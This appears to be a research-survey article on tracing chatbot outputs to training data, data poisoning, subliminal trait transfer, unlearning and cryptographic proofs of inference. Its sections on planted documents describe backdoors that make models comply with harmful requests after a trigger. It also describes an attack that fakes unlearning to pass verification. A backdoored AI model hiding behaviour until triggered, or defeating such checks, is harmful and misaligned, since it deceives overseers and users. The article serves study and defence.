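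Tracing one output with this method takes three to five times as much computation as the training run itself. The method also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, which can mean altering the procedure. Its language-model results cover only fine-tuning, not what the model had learned before. Its accuracy also falls as more data is removed.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), Chen, Golubovic and colleagues tried to share the computation among many outputs. They fine-tuned a model with 92 million weights on 2,048 short texts and tested 500 outputs. The exact method reached a correlation of 0.995 but needed a separate backward pass for every output. Their own method reached about 0.55 with 100 passes for all 500 outputs, and 0.39 with 50. Other methods that save computation do worse. In *Bayesian Influence Functions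 for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), a method that avoids H reached only 0.11 on a language model with 14 million weights, even after a wide search for the best settings. That test was also harder, because it removed half of the data.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that individual scores can hide how examples work together. Even a high correlation doesn't remove this problem. Suppose one answer needs either of two documents, and another needs both. The Shapley value gives each document a score of ½ in both cases, but deleting one document removes only the second answer. A provenance polynomial, a tool from database research, would distinguish the two cases by representing the first as a + b and the second as ab.

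### Do influential examples contain the fact?

A court or an engineer would probably want to see documents that state the disputed claim. Finding them is a different test from predicting the results of retraining. To test whether such documents can be found, Sindlinger and colleagues used their pairs of models to identify facts and grammatical patterns that a model learned only when the relevant sentences were in its training data. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring examples came from those sentences.

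The best method scored up to 86 per cent on one grammatical pattern, found in sentences such as "There are few cars". On facts, it scored at most 35 per cent on a general collection of texts and 26 per cent on Wikipedia. With one of the better methods, 66 per cent of the top examples on Wikipedia mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris but not France. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23" were also common.

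These examples may well have influenced the model, since frequent mentions of a city make it a more likely answer. But they would be odd evidence in a dispute about where a false statement came from. The models were also very small, and *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier findings that the gap between influential passages and passages that state the fact narrows in larger models.

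Tracing an output is harder when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When one document stated each fact, the attribution method TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact in different words, it found fewer than 10 per cent of them. The success rate of EK-FAC, another method, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced TRAK's success rate almost to zero. BM25, which only compares words, did well throughout, but the invented facts contained distinctive names that made them easy to match.

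Yu and colleagues traced much of the decline to how the methods calculate their scores. Only a few words in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their effect. The usual loss also gives little weight to words the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives a word a probability of p, the word's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so a word with a probability of 0.99 counts for only a hundredth of what it would without that factor. Part of the decline might still seem justified, because if 50 documents state a fact, removing any one of them should make little difference.

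They removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. This raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Removing the factor also helped in a separate test with real facts, in which they deleted the documents TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell by 40 per cent, compared with 8 per cent before the factor was removed. The main experiments took about 2,400 hours of computing on graphics processors, so a university could afford attribution at this scale, but it would be expensive for a single complaint.

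### Carrying database provenance into machine learning

Some researchers have tried to extend exact provenance records to machine learning. This works best for the steps before training, when software joins tables, fills in missing values and filters out rows, because many of these are database queries. *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (2022) combines provenance for these steps with Shapley values, which measure how much each piece of data matters to the finished model. An engineer can then trace a harmful training example to the original row that needs correcting.

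Provenance can also explain how a simple model used its inputs. In Glavic's example, a bank scores loan applications by multiplying the loan amount by −0.2, the applicant's assets by 0.6 and a criminal record by −0.3. After rescaling, an applicant called Peter scores −0.319, almost all of it from his criminal record. But the provenance record treats the three multipliers as given, although they would normally come from training. Glavic calls provenance relevant to explaining machine learning but "not a magical solution".

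*PrIU* (2020) goes further by recording provenance during training. The one-weight repair model shows why this is possible for simple models. With a label p for each repair, the weight is (2p₁ + 4p₂ + 6p₃ + 12p₄) / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄). Setting p₄ to 0 removes the fourth repair, and setting the other labels to 1 gives 12/3 = 4. This exactly matches retraining, whereas the influence function estimated 4.5. PrIU extends provenance polynomials to the matrix calculations in linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. It also handles logistic regression, which predicts a category, by replacing a curve in the calculation with short straight lines.

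The researchers left deep neural networks for future work. In a network, deleting one example changes the weights after the next step, which changes the gradient of every later example, so an exact expression would have to contain the whole training run. MAGIC follows the same chain of steps but calculates only the effect of a small change, so its predictions get worse as more data is deleted.

### Using an influence score in a dispute

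Influence scores are most useful for finding errors. If the chatbot keeps saying "30 days", an engineer can use the scores to choose a few hundred documents to read out of millions, then test the suspect ones by retraining a smaller model without them. A false lead wastes some time but does no other harm. The scores don't show which documents are wrong, so the engineer still has to compare the documents with the current law. Removing the wrong ones may not fix the model.

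A false lead is more serious when someone has been harmed. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, and a medical publisher's page has the highest influence score. The page may mention the drug without giving any dose. Even if it does give the wrong dose, a high score doesn't measure blame, just as causal responsibility in a database doesn't, because the developer may have ignored a correction. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to "unwarranted blame" and unfair payments.

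Copying is somewhat easier to establish. If a chatbot reproduces a long, distinctive passage and OLMoTrace finds it in the training data, the developer can hardly deny having had the text. But the model may have learned it from another copy, which could matter if the developer had licensed only one of the copies. Influence scores add little evidence of copying. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which concerns image generators, cautions that the scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation.

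Some researchers and companies nevertheless want to pay authors according to these scores. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) tested such a scheme on a small language model trained on 20 popular out-of-copyright books, treating 15 of them as if their authors were owed money. For each word or word fragment the model produced, the scheme split the payment equally among the 1,000 training examples with the highest scores. With TRAK scores, the 15 authors received 72 cents of every dollar.

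They then trained the model further on the authors' books. This should have made it depend on those books more, but the authors' share fell to 65 cents. As a model learns a text better, the text's gradient shrinks, which lowers the text's score. When they also made the model partly unlearn the free books, the authors' share fell to 26 cents. A language model used as a judge rated the output as matching the style of the right book more often than before. No one had changed the authors' data or the scoring.

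The strongest version also damaged the model, cutting its accuracy at predicting unseen passages from the authors' books from 68 to 48 per cent. A company would therefore lose some of the value it was trying to get cheaply. But even the mildest version reduced the authors' pay, and it was ordinary fine-tuning that a company might do for other reasons.

*What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), a paper on AI-generated music, argues that the choice of attribution technology will increasingly determine who gets paid. In Keating and colleagues' experiment, TRAK gave the authors 26 cents from the altered model, while a rival method called LoGra gave them 60 cents from the same model. An author who wanted to challenge the lower figure would need the model's weights and training data, which usually only the developer has.

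## What can be done when the training data is wrong?

If an engineer does trace the housing chatbot's "30 days" to particular training documents, the next step depends on what is wrong with them. Training data can be faulty in at least four ways, and a complete and accurate record of its origin would not reveal all of them.

| Fault | Example | Would a complete and accurate record of origin reveal it? |
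|---|---|---|
| False data | A page that gives last year's notice period | No, although the date may be a clue |
| Planted data | Pages an attacker wrote to change a model's behaviour | Only if someone already distrusts the source |
| Wrongly documented origin | Pirated books with an open licence | Yes |
| Data that carries an unwanted trait | Lists of numbers from a biased model | Only if someone tests the model that wrote them |

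### False data

The developer may have copied the housing office's page before the law changed, and recorded its address and collection date correctly. The record would not show that the figure is now wrong. But someone who knows when the law changed could use the dates to find every page about rent notices that the developer collected before then. That search would also return pages that are still correct and miss newer pages that repeat the old figure, so someone would have to read the results and check the newer pages too.

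### Planted documents

Data poisoning means adding documents to the training data to change how a model behaves. The attacker often wants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. The model behaves normally the rest of the time, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. That assumption implies that larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per weight.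 They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, training 72 models in all.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, and in none with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no protection.

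For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. If all the documents were about the same length, an auditor who read 10,000 random documents would have less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and with one, added by fine-tuning, that made a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning test, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. These are all simple behaviours, though, and 13 billion weights is small for a commercial model. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the later training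 that turns a model into an assistant.

A developer could have an accurate record of the address and collection date of all 250 poisoned pages and still notice nothing unusual. Some of the pages could even come from a respected site. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker might be able to manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, and the record would correctly list Wikipedia as the source of all that text. The record becomes useful once someone finds one poisoned page, because the developer can then look for others from the same site or account. An attacker who spread 250 pages across 250 sites would make that search much less useful.

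### Wrongly documented origins

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers, has checked how well the documentation of popular datasets matches their real origins. Its first audit, described in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covered 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections used for fine-tuning. The auditors looked for each dataset's licence by hand and compared it with the entries on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code.

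Depending on the site, 69 to 72 per cent of the entries listed no licence. The auditors found licences for many of these, reducing the share without one to about 30 per cent. They also found that the listed licence was too permissive for 29 per cent of the datasets on GitHub, 27 per cent on Hugging Face and 16 per cent on Papers with Code. Contributors had often mistaken a project's code licence for its data licence.

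The Initiative later extended its audit to nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80 per cent of the source material carried restrictions on commercial use. A developer who checked only a dataset's own licence would miss most of those restrictions.

Errors also accumulate as people reuse each other's work. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3 per cent of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Some licences require anyone who adapts a work to keep the same terms, but only 4.7 per cent of the chains that began with such a licence still had one at the end. When a model had a definite licence but its dataset had none, the dataset was among the most reused tenth of unlicensed datasets in 89.5 per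 cent of cases. Correcting the records of those datasets would therefore help many models.

Their sample comes only from the 7.1 per cent of Hugging Face models whose publishers list their training datasets, although disclosure laws may increase that share. An earlier audit by the same group, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), found that 96.5 per cent of datasets labelled with a permissive licence did not include the licence's text.

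The Books3 dataset, one of the best-known cases, circulated under an open-source licence even though its 196,640 books came from a pirate library. An accurate record of the books' origin would have revealed this mismatch. The piracy would have made no difference to what models learned, since a pirated copy has the same words as a purchased one, but it mattered in court. In a lawsuit against Anthropic, a judge held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and the company settled for $1.5 billion.

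### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, and in *Nature* the following year, that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from output unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they told GPT-4.1 to love a particular animal or tree, had it write number sequences, and trained a student on the numbers. The student named the teacher's favourite over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the student of a teacher with no favourite. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies also gave harmful answers, although the researchers had removed any numbers with negative associations.

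Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, restated in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), that a single small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the student has weights θ, and the teacher began as a copy of it but now has slightly different weights, θ + d. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by approximately Jd, where J is the matrix of slopes of the output with respect to the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number. To find out whether this change points towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

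dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖².

The right-hand side is a positive number times a squared length, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher unless Jd is zero. The same argument applies to a question about owls and to a list of numbers, but it requires both models to have started from the same weights, and it doesn't establish how far the student moves or whether it acquires any particular trait.

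The theorem concerns a teacher whose weights differ from the student's, but in many of the experiments only the teacher's instructions differed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that giving a model such an instruction has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal calculations. The student learns to add a similar vector. Different models represent the same concept differently, which helps explain why subliminal learning occurs mainly when the teacher and student are the same model.

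The effect isn't limited to numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, to love dolphins and had it paraphrase unrelated sentences. They used another model to discard unfaithful paraphrases, then trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The difference was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. It was 11 points for eagles and less than 4 for the other three animals.

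There is also evidence that subliminal learning is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 13 per cent with none. Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with LoRA. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 results have the same limitation.

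### Knowing which model wrote the data

Subliminal learning is the strongest argument for recording where training data came from. A reviewer could read every number in the owl-loving teacher's output and find nothing wrong. With a record of which model wrote the numbers, the reviewer could ask that model for its favourite animal. Gisler and colleagues found that their filters failed, but they think that provenance tracking and testing the teacher directly "may still be effective". The record would also show whether the teacher and student were versions of the same model. If they were, the data would need more scrutiny.

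A useful record would have to include the model's instructions as well as its name. In the main experiment, the owl-loving teacher and the neutral one were both GPT-4.1 and differed only in their instructions, so the label "generated by GPT-4.1" would be accurate for both datasets. Azarang found no platform that identifies the combination of model and instructions by default.

The reviewer would also have to know what to ask the teacher about. Egan and colleagues propose a way to find a trait that nobody suspects. They fine-tune a separate copy of one model on each of several datasets from the same teacher, then compare how the weights change. The datasets teach different skills to different degrees, but the trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. Their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and the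 matrix S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the influence of directions in which the changes vary more.

An engineer can then exaggerate the change in that direction and see what the model starts to talk about. In tests on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the method identified the animals that the teachers preferred. Removing the direction suppressed the preference and barely affected the model's other work. The method always produces some direction, even without a hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also works only if the developer knows which datasets came from the same teacher.

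Influence estimates can sometimes find the responsible data without such records, but their success varies by model and by the preference being traced. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested them on three models, with three animals for each. For a preference for dogs in one Qwen model, the best method ranked the number sequences well enough that training on the top 30 per cent had the full effect. It did worse for elephants in the same model. With an OLMo model, scores for whole sequences were almost useless for every animal except dogs. Scores for individual tokens were more reliable, but the results still varied and the researchers couldn't explain why.

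### Retraining without the bad data

Once the developer knows which data to remove, the surest repair is to delete it and train a new model from scratch, because a model can't depend on documents that were never in its training data. But the developer also has to find the other copies and paraphrases, and deleting outdated pages doesn't teach the model the current law. For the chatbot to answer "60 days", the developer would have to add a correct page to the training data or supply one in the prompt.

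Retraining a large model is also very expensive, and Mahari and colleagues describe training on data as "largely irreversible". If the old model generated training data for other models, those models may need retraining too, and they can only be identified from a record of which model generated which dataset.

Developers can reduce the retraining needed to remove a document by splitting the data into parts in advance, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. They then have to retrain only the model whose part contained the document, provided someone recorded which part that was. This suits small models better than large language models, which perform much better when trained on all the data together.

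The alternative is approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights of the finished model. One common method reverses training on the unwanted documents, making their words less likely, while training on other text so that the model keeps its abilities. Another uses influence functions to estimate how retraining would have changed the weights. In the earlier example with four repair times, this second method would leave a quarter of the 12-day repair's effect in the model.

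Nobody can calculate the remainder so easily for a language model. Weckbecker and colleagues describe unlearning as suppressing behaviour without removing the ability to produce it, and cite research in which a little further training brought the behaviour back. Filtering the data before training makes the behaviour much harder to restore. Good records are therefore most valuable before training begins, when a developer can still easily leave out a suspicious source.

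### Confirming that the data's influence is gone

After deleting a database row, an administrator can search for it to confirm that it is gone, then use deletion propagation to find the answers that depended on it. A language model has no row to look up, so according to *SMS* (2025), a test of unlearning must instead detect the data's influence before unlearning and find none afterwards. Formally, the test V must satisfy V(M, D) = 1 and V(U(M), D) = 0, where M is the original model, D is the data and U(M) is the model after unlearning.

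The simplest way to test whether a model has unlearned data is to ask it about that data. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) fine-tunes a language model on questions and answers, then scores how well the model reproduces an answer before and after unlearning. A drop from a high score to a low one counts as evidence of removal.

Such a test can be wrong in both directions. A model may still give the same answer after the data is gone. Sindlinger and colleagues' retrained model, for example, still got most of the deleted facts right. A retrained chatbot might well produce "30 days" because that is a common notice period. A model may also stop giving an answer that it could still produce if someone phrased the question differently.

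The best test of unlearning would compare the model with one that had never trained on the data, but producing that second model requires the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) notes that researchers therefore often use membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a document was in its training data. The survey distinguishes this evaluation from verification, which should certify the removal and put a limit on how wrong the certificate could be.

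A company that wants to avoid the cost of unlearning could also cheat. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that changes a model's responses to pass the usual tests but leaves its internal representation of the data unchanged. On average, the attack succeeded about 97 per cent of the time. The paper's own test, which compares the internal calculations of the original and unlearned models, rejected over 99 per cent of the deceptive submissions. It correctly classified honest and dishonest submissions 98.9 per cent of the time in one group of experiments and 94.9 per cent in the other. Some of the experiments removed whole classes of data, a typical task for models that sort inputs into categories, so the results may not carry over to a large chatbot.

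Backdoors are even harder to check. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could ask thousands of ordinary questions and get normal answers from a model that still has the backdoor.

Even successful unlearning removes data only from the model's weights. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that testing a model is not enough to show that the data is gone from the rest of the system, such as its memory and the documents it retrieves, or to rule out that a later update will bring the data back. Even if "30 days" were completely removed from the weights of the housing office's chatbot, the chatbot could still retrieve it from the office's outdated page.

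The test that Zhou and colleagues propose requires access to the internals of both models, which the company would have to provide. The auditor would also need assurance that the model being examined is the one the public uses.

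## What does a cryptographic or hardware proof of a computation establish?

An auditor who tests a company's model usually has to take the company's word that customers get the same one. The company could run one set of weights for the auditor and a cheaper set for everyone else, and the replies might not reveal the difference. Verifiable inference means methods that let an outsider check that a stated model produced a stated output from a stated input. (Inference is the running of a trained model, as opposed to its training.)

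A company can also serve the wrong model without committing fraud. Many companies run quantized models, which store each weight less precisely to save memory and computing time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that served the Kimi K2 model. On rough measures of tool use, some scored only 61 to 72 per cent for similarity to a reference version. The paper also describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

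### The statement a proof certifies

Suppose a provider has published a commitment c to its weights, which is a short value that fixes them without revealing them. A user sends the prompt x and gets back the reply y. A zero-knowledge proof of inference certifies this statement:

The provider knows weights W such that Commit(W) = c and F(W, x, r) = y.

F is the declared architecture, meaning the fixed sequence of calculations that turns the weights W and a prompt into text, and r is the random seed. "Zero-knowledge" means the proof reveals nothing about W beyond the truth of the statement. The provider can't swap the weights later, because finding a second set that fits the same commitment would require breaking the cryptography.

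*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) builds such a proof layer by layer. Before serving anyone, the provider splits the weights into pieces and hashes each piece, then repeatedly hashes the hashes in groups until only one remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the provider publishes the final hash, called the root, as its commitment to the weights. To show that a piece belongs to the committed weights, the provider needs only that piece and the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root.

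When a prompt arrives, the model runs as usual. The software turns the prompt into a table of numbers, each layer of the network transforms the table in turn, and the last layer gives the reply. The provider also commits to each intermediate result.

The provider then produces a separate proof for each layer, showing that the layer's output follows from its input and weights and that those weights belong to the published root. The outsider checks every proof and confirms that each layer takes the previous layer's committed output as its input. The outsider also checks that the final output matches the reply and that the root matches the one the provider announced. For a 32-layer model, Wang puts the chance that a false reply passes at no more than about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

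### Checking a sum without redoing it

A proof is of little use if checking it takes as much work as running the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a standard technique called sumcheck. Most of a language model's work is multiplying weights by inputs and adding the results. For example, if the weights are 3 and 5 and the inputs are 2 and 4, the provider claims that 3×2 + 5×4 = 26.

Draw a straight line through the weights, w(k) = 3 + 2k, which gives 3 at k = 0 and 5 at k = 1. Do the same for the inputs with a(k) = 2 + 2k. The product of the two lines is

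g(k) = (3 + 2k)(2 + 2k) = 6 + 10k + 4k².

The provider sends g. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26, then picks a random value of k, such as 7, and calculates g(7) = 272. The provider must then reveal w(7) = 17 and a(7) = 16, with evidence that both fit its commitments. Since 17 × 16 = 272, the checker accepts the claim.

To claim a total of 30 instead, the provider would have to send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of k, and Solberg draws k at random from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so the check will almost certainly expose the false one. For longer lists, the checker repeats the procedure, halving the list each round, so a billion entries take about 30 rounds. In practice, the provider computes each "random" value by hashing everything it has sent so far. Changing the claim changes the hash, so the provider can't choose a convenient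 value. Anyone can check the finished proof later.

Revealing w(7) leaks some information about the weights, so Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that proofs of this kind would expose a company's private weights after about 20,000 uses. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. Zero-knowledge systems mask the revealed values with fresh random numbers.

These proofs need exact arithmetic, but models normally run on rounded decimals, so the provider must convert the model into a version that uses only whole numbers. The proof then applies to the converted model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text. On two benchmarks, converted versions of two newer models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. An auditor relying on such proofs should therefore test the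 converted model.

### What lies outside the statement

The housing office's contractor could attach a valid proof to the reply "30 days" even though that notice period is wrong. The prompt x contains the passage from the outdated page, and the proof shows only that the committed weights turn x into the reply y. As with Wang and Wu's soundness theorem, the guarantee holds whether or not the inputs are accurate.

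The proof also doesn't test the weights. A model with a backdoor has a commitment just as a clean one does, and Wang explicitly excludes poisoned data and the verification of training. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) excludes the truth of anything outside tools return, such as search results.

A proof connects the reply to the commitment c, but it can't show by itself that the model is the one somebody evaluated. If the evaluator's report gives only a product name, nobody can tell whether the evaluated weights match c.

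Some steps inside a proof establish even less. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) caution in *TensorCommitments* that checks of a commitment "do not establish provenance". Such a check shows that the provider revealed the same numbers it had committed to, but those numbers could have come from somewhere other than the model. Only a check of the calculation connects the numbers to the model's weights.

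### Four ways to check a provider

Zero-knowledge proofs are the most demanding of four approaches.

| Approach | What it establishes | What the outsider must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights gave this output | The cryptography and the checking software | Many times the work of running the model |
| Commitment with spot checks | Large deviations are unlikely | The cryptography, and often experiments suggesting that cheating is hard to hide | From very little to a great deal, depending on the guarantee |
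| Statistical re-execution | The output fits a trusted copy, allowing for rounding | The checker's copy of the model and choice of threshold | Another run for each reply checked |
| Attestation by secure hardware | A chip signed a record of the software it loaded | The chip's maker and whoever has physical access | Suitable chips, but no mathematical proof to compute |

Researchers have found weaknesses in all four kinds of system, so an actual product may fall short of the guarantee in the table.

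### The price of a full proof

Full proofs have become much faster to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate, extrapolated from the 2024 system zkLLM, that proving a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, which they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds.

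Most of the FlashProve figures in the table below come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and the Sable figures come from Solberg.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Tokens per request | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Proving cost, compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
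| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB |
| Checking time on one processor thread or core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overhead ratios aren't directly comparable, because the teams measured them against different ways of running the model. Committing to the weights in FlashProve takes a further 39 minutes, but the provider does this once per model and can then use the commitment for about 16 million requests. Solberg puts the price of one 4,096-token Sable proof at 6.4 cents.

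The two systems also prove different things, so a buyer who asked only for "proof of inference" could get either kind of proof. Solberg, who has a rival system, points out that a FlashProve proof by default checks a single token, the one most likely to follow the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of tokens, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. Sable checks every token, the random choices and the point at which the reply ends.

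The software needs checking too. Anthropic's team proved the main security properties of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, but Pogorelec reports that the paper, the Lean version and the running code are separate, and the team doesn't promise that they match. Somebody still has to read the Lean statements to check that they express the intended properties, as mathematicians must with any theorem Lean accepts.

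Some of the performance figures for NanoZK are projections. Wang measured proofs of complete layers only for layers much smaller than those in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, Wang projects that each proof would take about 14 minutes on graphics processors if they handle the layers one after another.

### Checking only part of the work

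One way to reduce these costs is to record the whole computation but check only a random part of it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the provider commit to the activation of every neuron, meaning the number that each small unit of the network produces. The checker picks one unit in the output layer and asks for its activation and those of the units that feed into it. These must satisfy

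aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ),

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and φ is a fixed function. The checker then picks one of the units that fed into the first and repeats the test, continuing back to the prompt.

Their first idea was to test units at random, but this didn't work well. When they compared different models, the discrepancies usually appeared only in the later layers, so a random test of an early layer would often pass. A path from the output to the prompt avoids this problem because it has to cross every layer.

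This method cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds compared with full cryptographic proofs, though its proofs are moderately larger. Its guarantee is also much weaker. It covers a provider that uses a model with substantially different behaviour, but not every possible alteration. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging the record and none succeeded, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that forgery is impossible. The opened values also reveal information about the model.

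TensorCommitments is another method that requires little computation. A language model's internal numbers form grids, for example with one direction for layers and another for positions in the text. Earlier commitments flattened each grid into one long list and fitted a polynomial to it. Baser and colleagues keep the grid's shape by fitting polynomials with several variables. In one test with 4,096 numbers, arranging them in two dimensions instead of one cut the fitting time from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds.

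For LLaMA 2, their method added 0.97 per cent to the model's running time, and checking took 0.12 per cent of that time. The checker examines only some layers, chosen by their estimated effect on the output, so the chance of catching a wrong reply depends on which layers are chosen. The method also requires a trusted party to generate some initial parameters and keep part of the calculation secret.

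FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Liang Song, tries to combine spot checks with secrecy and a mathematical guarantee. It works on the model as it normally runs, so the provider doesn't have to convert the model's values to whole numbers. The provider records the inputs and outputs of each block of calculations, and the proof covers a random selection of blocks and generated tokens. For each selected block, the proof recalculates the output from the recorded input and allows a small margin for rounding. Because each recalculation starts from recorded numbers, rounding errors don't accumulate from one block to the next.

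FlashProve-Next takes 105 samples from each of three categories of the work, 315 in all. By default, the guarantee applies only if at least half of some category is wrong. Each sample from that category then misses the fault with a probability of at most ½, and all 105 miss it with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The provider could keep trying until it got a selection that missed the fault, but even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its total probability of success would be only about 2⁻⁴¹.

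There is no guarantee below the threshold, so a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song argues that this matters less than it seems, because the most likely ways to save money, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, make nearly all of the recorded work wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent would require 2,073 samples and cost about 6.6 times as much.

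Measured proving times are still long for the size of the models. With 153 samples and a weaker guarantee, one proof for a model with 600 million weights took 450 seconds on a graphics processor and was 8 MiB. A one-time preparation of that model took about another hour. Song hasn't yet proved that this version is zero-knowledge. A proof for a 30-billion-weight model took 1.5 seconds, but it covered a narrower statement and exposed the pieces of the weights that it checked.

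### Running the model again

A checker who has the weights can run the same prompt again and compare the replies, but they often differ even when the provider is honest. Computers round after each step, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back down, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01.

The order depends on how many other requests the server is processing, and on its hardware and software. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model, prompt and software gave different outputs on different graphics processors. A tiny difference can change one word, and the rest of the reply then continues from that word.

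A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always chooses the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at this setting on a large Qwen model produced 80 different replies. The lab also wrote software that removes the variation as long as the hardware and programs stay the same, but an outside checker will often have different hardware from the provider.

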